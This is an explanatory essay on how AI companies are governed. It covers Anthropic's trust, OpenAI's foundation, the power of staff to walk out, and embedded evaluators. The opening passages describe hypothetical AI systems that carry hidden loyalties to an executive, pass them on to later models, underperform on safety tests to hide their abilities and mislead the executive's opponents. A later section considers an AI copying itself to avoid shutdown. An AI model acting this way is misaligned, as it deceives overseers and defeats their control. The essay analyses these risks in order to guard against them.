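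An AI system could also have a hidden loyalty, appearing to serve a company or government while working for somebody else, most likely an executive of the company that built it. In 2025 the researchers thought it would be very difficult to build such a loyalty into a prominent model unnoticed, because it took a lot of technical work that colleagues would see. If AI systems did that work, there might be no colleagues to notice, and each generation of models could pass the loyalty on to the next. Davidson said in the interview that it might be enough for 10% of an army's AI systems to be secretly loyal to a plotter, if the other 90% did nothing in a crisis.

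The third risk is that a few people get exclusive access to the strongest systems. AI companies already use new models internally for months before releasing them. As models become more dangerous, a company may sensibly restrict which employees can use them, but a chief executive could demand unrestricted and unmonitored access, perhaps citing productivity. Senior executives can also direct more computing power to their own projects.

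Each of these risks makes the others worse. A chief executive with an openly obedient AI workforce could order it to build hidden loyalties into later models. Those models could then perform badly on safety tests to hide their abilities, or give the executive's opponents misleading advice.

### How much of the work AI does now

Forethought's researchers were describing AI much more capable than any that existed in April 2025. It would surpass the best human experts at weapons development, strategic planning and hacking, and a company could run millions of copies of it. They acknowledged broad disagreement about when such AI would arrive, if ever, but noted that many researchers and industry leaders thought it plausible within five or ten years. The dangers from obedient and secretly loyal systems also depend on governments or armies using them widely.

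To withstand a staff revolt, a chief executive only needs software that can do enough of the company's work to make a walkout bearable. Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures on how much work its model, Claude, does. Claude's share of the code added to Anthropic's codebase rose from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025 to more than 80% by May 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. In October the figure was 90%, according to LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026), a report on the company's share-offering documents.

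Research involves much more than writing code, so in September Anthropic published a broader index in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*, a Reuters story on KSL, reports that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026. AI collaborated with people on more than 90% of the work and did none of it fully autonomously.

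The Chinese technology news site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's internal AI research and development work, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents. Claude studied how staff carried out these tasks, and a separate Claude evaluator rated AI's role from 0 (no AI) to 5 (full autonomy). At level 4, AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction while a human supervises.

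Claude was thus grading its own contribution, and outsiders can only partly check the result. METR had close access to the company for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

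It is also unclear how much more Anthropic achieves as a result. Its contributors added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021–2024. The Decoder reports that Anthropic thought this overstated the gain in productivity, and that the median estimate among its staff was a fourfold gain. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, used standard economic models to estimate that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output. Kwa (2026) assumes that the new code is as good as the old, and notes that some colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

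### What automation does to the exit threat

OpenAI's directors gave way in 2023 because the company would have been worth little without its staff. The coordination game that helped to explain the revolt can also show what automation changes. In that game, staying was worth s(1 − x) to each employee, where x was the share of colleagues who left. Suppose that AI can do a fraction a of the work of those who leave. Staying is then worth s(1 − (1 − a)x), and an employee does better by leaving only if

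x > (1 − r/s) / (1 − a)

where r is again the value of the best job elsewhere. The table shows the tipping points when s is 10.

| Share of leavers' work AI can do (a) | Tipping point if the outside offer is worth 9 | Tipping point if the outside offer is worth 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 70% |
| 25% | 13% | 93% |
| 50% | 20% | None |
| 80% | 50% | None |
| 95% | None | None |

Without AI, a very good outside offer can lead all the staff to leave once 10% have gone. If AI can do 80% of their work, half the staff must leave before the rest want to follow. If it can do 95%, the remaining employees would rather stay however many colleagues leave. Outside offers may also get worse, because a rival with capable AI agents would have less reason to hire 770 people in a weekend.

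Anthropic's figure of 26% is not an estimate of *a*, because people still supervise the tasks that Claude leads, and much of that work might stop if they all left. Automation could even make the last few employees more powerful. If a company came to depend on thirty people who understood how its agents worked, they could easily organise a walkout. But a leader could also choose those thirty for their loyalty and pay them enough to stay loyal. The exit threat may therefore become concentrated in a small group before it disappears.

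If employees' threat to quit had carried less weight, OpenAI's board could have waited to see who really left. But a weaker threat would also make it harder for employees to restrain their leader, because a chief executive who can do without them has less reason to listen.

Staff at AI companies still speak up. *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum, reports that 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to support international work on ways to control the speed of automated AI development. However, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also called for a slowdown, so the signatories from Anthropic, at least, were hardly opposing their own leader.

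Voting rights could preserve some of the employees' influence. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), employees other than the founders will receive a special class of shares with votes on a limited set of matters. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the company's trust. The founders would need the employees' support to do so, and an employee's vote still counts even if AI takes over their job. But the company's leaders have a large say in who works there.

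### Passwords and computing power

Suppose a board dismisses the chief executive of a largely automated company. If the AI agents take instructions from whoever holds the office, the successor could have a working company within hours. The officials Weber described kept working after Bismarck resigned because they were loyal to the office, and software could be even more dependable. In that case, automation would make the board's formal authority much stronger than it was at OpenAI.

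The result would be very different if the agents put the old chief executive's instructions first, or if only he and two friends could change their settings. The board could still legally appoint a successor, but the successor might be unable to log in. The old chief executive might not keep this advantage for long, because the data-centre provider's contract is with the company and a court could order him to hand over the passwords. But a few days can decide a dispute like this, as they did in 2023.

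Control of computing power, access to the best models and administrator credentials would therefore matter more than popularity with the staff. Directors can check who has these before a dispute by asking who can change the agents' instructions, who can lock out other users and who could do so if the chief executive refused. An outside supplier of computing power could also strongly influence the outcome, as Microsoft did at OpenAI.

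Automation also changes what the board can learn. OpenAI's directors heard about their chief executive's conduct from Sutskever and other senior people, and software may not report such conduct unprompted. AI agents can leave far more complete records than people do, but somebody has to read them. KSL reports that about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. According to IT之家, automated monitoring flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and about fifty reach a human reviewer. Directors would learn of a problem only if the monitoring system flagged it and the reviewers passed it on.

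### AI on the board's side

AI could also help overseers. *How AI could raise the standard of corporate governance* (Jørgensen and Heide, 2026) argues that AI is beginning to narrow the information gap between boards and executives. Directors can now do analysis for which they once depended on management, and investors and courts may come to expect it of them. Marlen Heide works for the World Economic Forum. Jørgensen has a commercial interest in this view because she works for Board Intelligence, which sells AI software to boards.

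Aghion and Tirole's model still supports her argument for some boards. In the numerical example, a board that could learn about the business more easily gained a lot when congruence was 0.1, but was slightly worse off when it was 0.5. AI tools might therefore be most valuable to a board whose aims differ sharply from the chief executive's, such as one with a safety mission.

Some directors use AI to raise objections that would be awkward coming from a colleague. *Bots in the boardroom* (Birchall, 2026) describes a director at a company that makes many acquisitions who asks an AI to argue against every deal. In April 2026 Lloyds became the first company in the FTSE 100, the index of Britain's largest listed companies, to acknowledge using an AI agent to support its board.

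Surveys differ on how common it is for directors to use AI. OnBoard (2026), which sells board software, found that 92% of the directors it surveyed used AI for board work. Deloitte's *Board use of AI* (2026), which covered 92 public companies and 14 private ones, found that 47% of the public companies did not expressly support such use. Another 25% allowed it but provided no standard tools. The results may be compatible, because Deloitte mostly surveyed company secretaries and lawyers, and 71% of those at public companies did not know whether their directors had used AI for meetings. Many directors may be using their own tools without telling anyone. Some of the use that respondents reported may also have been by managers preparing board papers.

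An AI tool that reads only the board papers is limited by what management puts in them. If the papers for OpenAI's directors did not mention the launch of ChatGPT, no summary of them would have revealed it. A tool with access to the company's internal systems might have found it, but management would normally have to grant that access. Adams and Ferreira's theory suggests that a chief executive who values control may share less information with directors who are better able to interfere.

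Management also often teaches the board about AI. Deloitte found that 77% of public companies' boards had received briefings or training on AI from management in the previous six months, while 26% had heard from outside experts. Only 8% of the companies expected directors to check AI output for accuracy or have a human review it. If management also chooses the board's AI tool, it may decide which documents the tool can search and may be able to see what directors ask. Directors of an AI developer might even use a model made by the company they oversee. Directors would do better to choose their own tool, ideally from another supplier, and test it on questions they can already answer.

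A leader might also like AI in the boardroom because it makes directors easier to replace. Birchall reports that one chief executive half-jokingly wanted to swap a couple of board members for AI and asked whether the AI could cost half their pay. "I want to make them nervous," he said. Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund has given an AI system a seat and a vote on its board, although the country's financial regulator considers this illegal. Whoever configures such a system may in effect control its vote.

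### The comparison with switching off an AI

Roko (2023), in *Why can't you just turn it off?*, disputed the common claim that somebody could simply switch off a dangerous AI. Roko argued that OpenAI's directors had just tried to "turn off" the company's rush towards smarter-than-human AI by dismissing Altman, and that staff who hoped to get rich had made them back down. Roko also thought that people may not take the danger seriously until the AI is too powerful to stop.

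Soon after Altman's return, Steve Newman made a more detailed argument in *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?* (Newman, 2023). He set aside whether the board was right and asked why its decision had not held. He argued that shutting down a popular AI system does obvious harm to its owners, employees and customers, while everyone else gains protection from a disaster that might never have happened. It is therefore always tempting to wait for better evidence. NASA waited in this way in 2022, when it left its Artemis I rocket on the launch pad as a storm approached. By the time a hurricane was clearly forming, it was too late to move the rocket.

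A shutdown can also be hard to carry out. Newman pointed out that Microsoft ran its own copies of OpenAI's GPT-4 model, so OpenAI could not have shut down every copy by itself. When Microsoft withdrew its offensive chatbot Tay in 2016, somebody accidentally turned it back on a week later.

A reader of Newman's essay objected that OpenAI's directors lost support only when it became clear that they had no real reason to dismiss Altman. On this view, switching off an AI would work if the reason were good enough. A better explanation might well have helped the board, but Murati and Sutskever knew much of the case against Altman and still signed the staff letter. Evidence that an AI system is dangerous may also be technical and disputed. Newman proposed setting clear criteria in advance and leaving the decision to an independent group, much as a range safety officer decides when to destroy a failed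 rocket.

The comparison also overlooks differences between a chief executive and a computer program. Altman could ring his employees, negotiate with investors and accept a job at Microsoft, but software has no legal right to do any of these things. One of Roko's commenters added that the directors had tried to turn off an AI company rather than an AI. The analogy may be weaker still, because Newman himself quoted the journalist Ezra Klein's conclusion that the dispute was "a pure fight over control" and had nothing to do with safety.

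Businesses that rely on software will still defend it out of self-interest. Newman thought that shutting down an AI system that the world economy depended on might be like shutting off the internet. Unlike a chief executive, a capable system might also copy itself to other computers.

A single case is weak evidence. After OpenAI appointed Shear, a commenter told Roko, "you were entirely wrong", but Altman was back within days. Most dismissals of chief executives last, so a different example would have suggested the opposite lesson. Companies have also switched off real AI systems when governments made them. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy in 2023, and Anthropic disabled two of its models for all customers in June 2026. It is less clear whether a company would withdraw a profitable model if only its own directors wanted to.

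## Trusts, foundations and safety committees inside AI companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have each given a body without ordinary shareholders' interests the power to block decisions. At Anthropic, a trust whose members own no shares chooses most of the directors. At OpenAI, a nonprofit foundation chooses all of its directors, and one of the foundation's committees can stop the release of a model.

Both companies are also public benefit corporations. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, uses Twitter to explain what that status adds. In 2022, Elon Musk offered far more for Twitter than its directors' advisers thought it was worth. According to Gadinis, the directors' duties would have obliged them to accept such a high offer even if they had thought Musk the wrong person to run the company. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes him as saying that a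 public benefit charter is meant to avoid this situation.

However, the charter allows directors to put the public first but does not require it. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company wanted something more because public benefit corporation status does not make directors answer to the public or give them a reason to act in its interest. If shareholders elect every director, directors risk losing their seats for disappointing shareholders but not for disappointing the public.

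### How Anthropic's trust could stop a release

Anthropic's trust has five seats. Trustees serve one-year terms, and the company pays them only for their time. Anthropic says the existing trustees choose new ones "in consultation with the company". In October 2026 there were four trustees. Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a global health charity, chaired the trust. The others were Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank, and the physicist Christopher Stubbs.

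According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, the trust can generally elect and remove a majority of the directors (four of seven). It has no vote on other shareholder matters and no claim on profits.

To stop a dangerous model, the trustees would therefore have to learn about it and then work through the directors. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, loops (2026), a user of the online forum LessWrong, studied the company's certificate of incorporation shortly before the share sale. Anthropic had to notify the trust before certain actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model or a change in the ownership of most of its shares. loops mentions no such duty for ordinary releases.

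Once they knew, the trustees could ask their directors to act and replace any who refused. The board would then have to meet and vote. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule in the prospectus leaving release decisions to the board. Directors could still make those decisions under their general authority over the business, but a company can release a model faster than trustees can replace a director.

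### The seat that could decide a dispute

The trust has a one-vote majority on Anthropic's board, so it loses that majority if one of its appointees leaves, which has already happened once. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the original plan, under which the trust would elect a gradually increasing number of directors. On 14 April 2026, Anthropic announced that the trust's appointees now made up a majority of the board. On 22 May one of them, Jay Kreps, stepped down. Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, pointed out that this left three directors chosen by the trust and three others. Kreps's seat was still empty in late October, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic上市在即* (凤凰网, 2026).

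Under the certificate that loops studied, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. A single vacancy among the trust's four seats thus turned its four-to-three majority into an effective three-to-four minority. Amodei presumably could not use his casting vote on his own dismissal, but he would not need it, because three votes out of six are not enough to dismiss anyone.

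The trust may not be free to fill all four seats as it likes. 凤凰网 reports that one is a "designated" seat. If the trust nominates someone for it, or removes its occupant without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the decision and put it to an employee vote. The trust can therefore be sure of only three directors, the same number as the founders choose. In a serious dispute, the employees might choose the seventh. This probably explains at least part of Mowshowitz's conclusion that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

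With an employee vote, the trustees would find out what the staff thought before a new director took office, without anyone having to threaten to resign, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023. But the staff of a successful company are likely to support its chief executive, as OpenAI's did. And if the nominating committee were friendly to the trust, it would never call a vote.

### Who could end the trust

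A large enough majority of shareholders can change or end the trust without the trustees' consent. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) describes research by Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, and Idan Reiter, a doctoral student there, who consider this power the best feature of the design. Fried expects the trustees to push the company in a certain direction without going too far, because they know that investors can remove them.

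The Financial Times has reported that ending the trust requires 85% of the voting power. If so, anyone with more than 15% of the votes can block that. Who holds more than 15% depends on whether the count includes the founders' special share.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, describes a share in Anthropic that belongs to a company owned by the seven founders. The share carries 50.1% of the votes on almost everything that shareholders decide, however many new shares Anthropic issues. If most of the founders cannot agree, its votes are split in the same proportions as those of ordinary shareholders. The share lapses if the founders' company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days.

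If the special share counts in a vote to end the trust, the founders can block it, because everyone else together has only 49.9% of the votes. If the founders want to end the trust, they need another 34.9 percentage points, or about 70% of the remaining votes. If the founders are deadlocked, the special share would follow the ordinary votes, so 85% of those would be enough.

If the share does not count, it is unclear whether the founders could block a removal. The seven founders each own about 240 million shares, together roughly 10% of the company. Their part of the ordinary votes is larger because Amazon and Google hold mainly non-voting shares, but it may still be below 15%. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, but giving shares away does not always mean giving up the votes. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*,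 reports that Amodei votes the shares of two charities.

Fried made his argument in June 2026, before the prospectus set out the founders' voting rights. If the founders' votes count toward removing the trust, investors alone cannot remove it, but four of the seven founders could with the support of enough investors. The trustees would then have more to fear from the founders, including the chief executive they are supposed to oversee, than from investors. That would change if the founders left, and Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough of them have gone.

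### What OpenAI promised two attorneys general

The foundation's powers over OpenAI's business are harder to withdraw than an ordinary company policy, because OpenAI agreed to them in a memorandum with California's attorney general in October 2025. The memorandum also lets the Safety and Security Committee demand changes to safety procedures and halt a release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds.

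Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, added the condition that OpenAI's directors must consider only the company's mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, on questions of safety and security. Unlike Nvidia's directors, they therefore could not defend a decision about safety by pointing to the share price. But the condition applies only once directors accept that a question concerns safety, and a director who wants to release a profitable model can sincerely conclude that it is safe. OpenAI must also tell Jennings's office in advance about major changes to its governance.

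Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities, the normal release process begins with an internal Safety Advisory Group, which assesses the risks and recommends safeguards. Altman, or someone he designates, then decides whether the model is safe enough. If they approve the release, it goes ahead unless the board's safety committee intervenes, so the committee has to hear about a problem early and understand it well enough to object. Murati's testimony about the deployment safety board, if accurate, shows that one false statement can cause a model to miss an internal review.

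According to Fried, nearly every foundation director also sits on the company's board. If that board approved a dangerous model, most of the foundation directors, who have the power to remove its members, would have to remove themselves. Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law at UCLA, told Stokel-Walker that for directors in this position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

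Two foundation directors are partly outside this overlap. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who was one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust, became a foundation director in September 2026. He attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

Unlike Anthropic's trust, the OpenAI foundation also has money at stake, because it owns 26% of the company. If OpenAI were worth $1 trillion and delaying a model reduced that by 5%, the foundation would lose $13 billion on paper. Its directors would not keep that money themselves, but they could spend it on medical research or AI safety, so they might honestly believe that releasing the model quickly would serve humanity better.

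### The two designs against the five mechanisms

| Mechanism | Anthropic's trust | OpenAI's foundation and safety committee |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Advance notice of some major transactions; otherwise depends on its directors and the company | Most foundation directors also see the company's board papers; the committee relies largely on staff to identify risks |
| Exit | Employees may get a vote on one director, but they can still threaten to leave | No new protection against a staff revolt |
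| Outside allies | Ordinary shareholders cannot outvote united founders; large funders still have leverage | Two attorneys general could support the foundation; investors could press for weaker rules |
| Appointments | Trustees choose their successors after consulting the company; founders choose three directors | The foundation chooses every director, but Altman sits on its board and helped to select its first new members |
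| Rule changes | Reportedly 85% of the voting power to end the trust | OpenAI would have to renegotiate with the attorneys general |

Both designs are most effective at limiting leaders' power to change the rules. An AI company can drop a voluntary policy with its own board's approval, but neither Altman nor Amodei can abolish these bodies alone. OpenAI's arrangement may be easier to renegotiate. Fried told Gioino he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the agreement when its structure got in the way of selling shares at a good price.

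OpenAI foundation directors who also sit on the company's board hear about its products and finances directly, whereas Anthropic's trustees hear about them from others. The overlap gives OpenAI's directors better information but makes them less independent, much as in Adams and Ferreira's model of friendly boards.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has done much to stop staff from following a dismissed leader to a rival. If the trust's directors dismissed Amodei, or the foundation dismissed Altman, another company could still offer the staff jobs under their old leader. OpenAI's two-thirds rule has also made a dismissal harder.

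Investors can also put pressure on a company through funding, even if they have no votes. Mowshowitz estimates that Anthropic has promised to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power and has $131 billion on hand. It can pay the difference only if its revenue keeps growing or investors provide more. Rijo reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. If a trust held back Anthropic's best model for six months, it might therefore put some of that funding at risk under terms already in the contract, without any investor having to make a threat.

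The stock market listing on 19 November 2026 gave the company a public share price. Unlike Nvidia's shareholders, those angry about a delay could not vote out the trust's directors, but many employees also hold shares and might blame the trust for their losses. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, recommends that investors test whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target.

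### Ben & Jerry's and the sale in Israel

The American ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's gave a similar body much stronger protection. When the consumer goods company Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to an independent board that would protect the brand's social mission. Unilever could not easily remove the independent directors, who chose their own successors, but it kept responsibility for the brand's finances and operations.

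For about two decades, any disagreements stayed private. In 2021 the independent board announced that it would not renew the licence of the company that sold Ben & Jerry's in Israel. Unilever objected. Several American states sold Unilever investments held by their pension funds, and Unilever's shares fell 8% in a week and by more than a fifth in six months. Ben & Jerry's was only a small part of Unilever, so the dispute is unlikely to explain the whole fall.

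The independent directors had wanted to end sales of the ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls, but in 2022 their efforts led Unilever to give the Israeli company the permanent right to sell it there. Unilever later spun off its ice cream business.

People appointed to guard a mission can hurt investors and also defeat their own purpose, which Fried and Reiter call the "Ben & Jerry's risk". Fried thinks this happened at OpenAI in 2023. The directors distrusted Sam Altman and wanted to stop him from leading the company, but he still leads it, while they and many safety researchers have left. Sutskever and Murati later founded their own AI companies without a body appointed to guard the mission.

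This argument rests on what happened after the directors acted and mostly leaves out what would have happened if they had waited. If Gwern's reading of the board is right, Altman was close to gaining a majority of its votes, and Toner might have lost her seat anyway. There are also very few cases to learn from, since Fried and Reiter found only three companies, including Anthropic, that had ever given such guardians power over investors. The Ben & Jerry's board quietly influenced the company for twenty years before one disastrous fight, and it may have done some good in that time.

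In Israel, Unilever got round the independent board's veto without abolishing the board, by transferring the disputed business to someone outside the board's authority. An AI company could try something similar by moving a model to a partner or subsidiary. The trust's right to advance notice before Anthropic transfers a capable model is therefore useful, although it gives the trustees only time to respond, not a veto.

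### DeepMind's attempt to become independent of Google

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI company, in 2014. DeepMind's founders then spent years negotiating for a structure that would limit Google's control, because they thought no single corporation should control the most powerful AI. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that they had proposed a legal form used by nonprofits, and that Google had ended the talks.

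DeepMind's leaders had several of the advantages that helped Altman. They knew far more about the technology than Google's directors did, and they had hired some of the best researchers in the field. But Google could enforce its formal authority as DeepMind's owner because it also supplied the company's computers and for years covered losses of hundreds of millions of pounds. DeepMind's staff also made no public threat to leave.

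DeepMind's founders had the most bargaining power before they sold the company to Google. Google promised them an ethics board as part of the purchase but never published its membership. The attorneys general did better with OpenAI because they negotiated while it still needed something from them. Anthropic's founders did not need an owner's permission, and Fried observes that they could have chosen any structure they liked.

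### Which criticisms of the trust still stand

In 2024 Zach Stein-Perlman, who blogged about AI companies' safety practices at AI Lab Watch, argued that Anthropic's trust might be unable to do anything shareholders disliked. Anthropic had not published the trust agreement or the size of the majority that could override the trust. It had also not revealed who the trustees and directors were, or whether the trust had elected anyone. Stein-Perlman suspected that the details were weak and would embarrass the company.

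A commenter suggested the opposite, that the details might be strong and would frighten investors who remembered OpenAI. Someone replied that Anthropic hardly seemed to be hiding this. Amodei had publicly described investors who worried that "this body of random people" could act against shareholder value.

Later disclosures have answered several of these complaints. The names of the trustees and directors are public, and the trust has elected directors. Stein-Perlman also feared that Amazon and Google might together own enough shares to end the trust. But their shares are mainly non-voting, and Rijo reports that Amazon's stake cannot exceed 12%.

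The complaint about secrecy took much longer to resolve. According to Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, the trust's terms were still undisclosed on 22 October 2026, four days before Anthropic filed its prospectus. For three years, outsiders had to rely on the company's own account of how its main safeguard worked. The prospectus describes who can elect whom. loops had also asked Anthropic to publish a separate voting agreement, which might bind the trust to appoint directors in certain ways.

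The trustees' independence remains a concern. The founders helped select the first trustees, and Frazier called reliance on five people "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge, left the trust in August to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. There is no evidence that the prospect of a job affected his work as a trustee. Still, a trustee who hopes to work for the company has a reason to avoid offending its leaders. A waiting period between the two roles would be a simple remedy.

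Critics also doubt that the trustees know enough about the dangers most specific to AI. Kingston thought in 2026 that the trust was strong in foreign policy and economics but had less expertise on the risk of losing control of AI systems, although Bernanke had endorsed a book about that danger. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. The appointment of Stubbs, an astrophysicist, adds scientific experience but does not fill this gap. Trustees can hire or consult experts, including the evaluators who now work inside the company, but they still have to recognise when they need an expert's help.

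Aprill thinks OpenAI's agreement with the attorneys general protects its mission better than earlier plans, under which the nonprofit would mainly have handed out grants. But Fried argues that Altman selected the foundation's directors, and that they are no more constrained than the directors who dismissed him. Fried doubts that the current members will do "anything crazy", though he thinks a structure should still work when less congenial people replace them.

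Investors' power to end Anthropic's trust reassures Fried, who worries that trustees will act rashly if nobody can stop them. Stein-Perlman fears that the same power will keep the trustees from ever acting. Which of them is right depends on how often a safety body will need to do something that most investors oppose. If that is rare and investors are usually sensible, the power does little harm. If the greatest danger comes from a very profitable model, investors are most likely to end the trust when it is most needed.

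### No public test so far

Neither the trust nor OpenAI's foundation and safety committee has publicly overruled its company's chief executive since these arrangements took their present form. Outsiders cannot tell whether these bodies have won arguments in private, had no serious disagreement with the chief executive, or decided not to pursue one. They may have influenced decisions without using a veto, because a chief executive who expects one may withdraw the proposal first.

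The vacancy on Anthropic's board is weaker evidence. The trust's main power is appointing directors, yet five months after Kreps left, it had not filled his seat. Doing so would have restored the trust's majority without hurting Anthropic's products or revenue. The trustees may have been looking for the right person before the share sale, but Amodei had the casting vote in the meantime.

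## Outside access, protected disclosure and shared control

Anthropic's trustees and OpenAI's safety committee can act only on problems they hear about, and most of what they hear comes from the company. An outside evaluator, or an employee with legal protection, could tell them more. Other safeguards divide control of the technology so no leader can use it alone.

### Evaluators with a desk at the company

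An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with nearly the same access to a company's staff and systems as an employee. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that METR had begun to work on these terms. Six METR staff have company laptops, desks and roughly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

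METR will publish its findings, and Anthropic gave up the right to veto them. The company can still demand redactions in categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Anthropic's other evaluators, including the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, have less access and narrower rights to publish.

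A month later, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research writes in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that six of its staff will spend four months studying whether OpenAI's models try to subvert their developers' control. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will mainly advise OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that this looks a lot like contract work.

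The fourth assessor, the nonprofit lab Transluce, set out its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The pilot lasts six weeks from early December, and Transluce takes no payment. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides on requests for more access. It can ask Transluce to redact any non-public information, and Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which may be the most capable ones.

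Under a different restriction, Apollo Research cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an employee told Apollo about a pattern of deception, like the one Sutskever described to OpenAI's directors in 2023, Apollo might have to ask the company to confirm it. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could at least reveal that. OpenAI can also request delays in publication, but it may not demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable.

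These arrangements mainly address the information problem. Under Transluce's terms, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee will receive the full, unredacted report, and Transluce can take complaints straight to the committee. Management still influences the report by deciding what Transluce may see, but it cannot edit the version the committee reads.

Altman had promised on 12 September to match Anthropic's commitment to employee-level access. Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's pilot but concludes that it falls short of that promise, and Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Because the terms are short, OpenAI can also let an agreement lapse instead of expelling an assessor who finds something embarrassing. Transluce and OpenAI intend to do a broader assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details.

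### What METR learned from private documents

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, done before METR staff began working inside the company, show what even limited access can reveal. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the private version of the August report. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning its models pursuing goals their developers did not intend, was low as of July 2026.

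The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. They gave much less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anyone who read only the company's conclusion would have missed the most worrying point, that the main reason for the low risk would disappear as the models improved.

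Anthropic could have vetoed this review or redacted any part of it, but it did neither. Even an unused veto makes published reviews harder to interpret, because readers cannot know whether the company blocked other reviews. This is why Anthropic's decision in October to give up its veto over METR's embedded work matters.

Anthropic's statements about the speed of its research are a similar case. In August, the company wrote publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private report gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher than two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the report's indicators. The public statement was consistent with these numbers, but it sounded more certain than the company was.

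METR then made its own assessment. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and held about fifteen interviews. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

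The public cannot check most of this. For that assessment, METR had agreed that Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a much broader scope than the categories announced in October. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing. The narrower categories may lead to fewer redactions, though "model architecture" could still cover much of the important information.

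Cotra (2026) explains in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* why a trustworthy evaluator's verdict is not enough. Nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, so experts can disagree about the same evidence. An AI evaluator often has to use personal judgement, unlike an accountant, who can certify that accounts follow known rules. If the evidence stays secret, other researchers cannot challenge that judgement or turn it into a standard.

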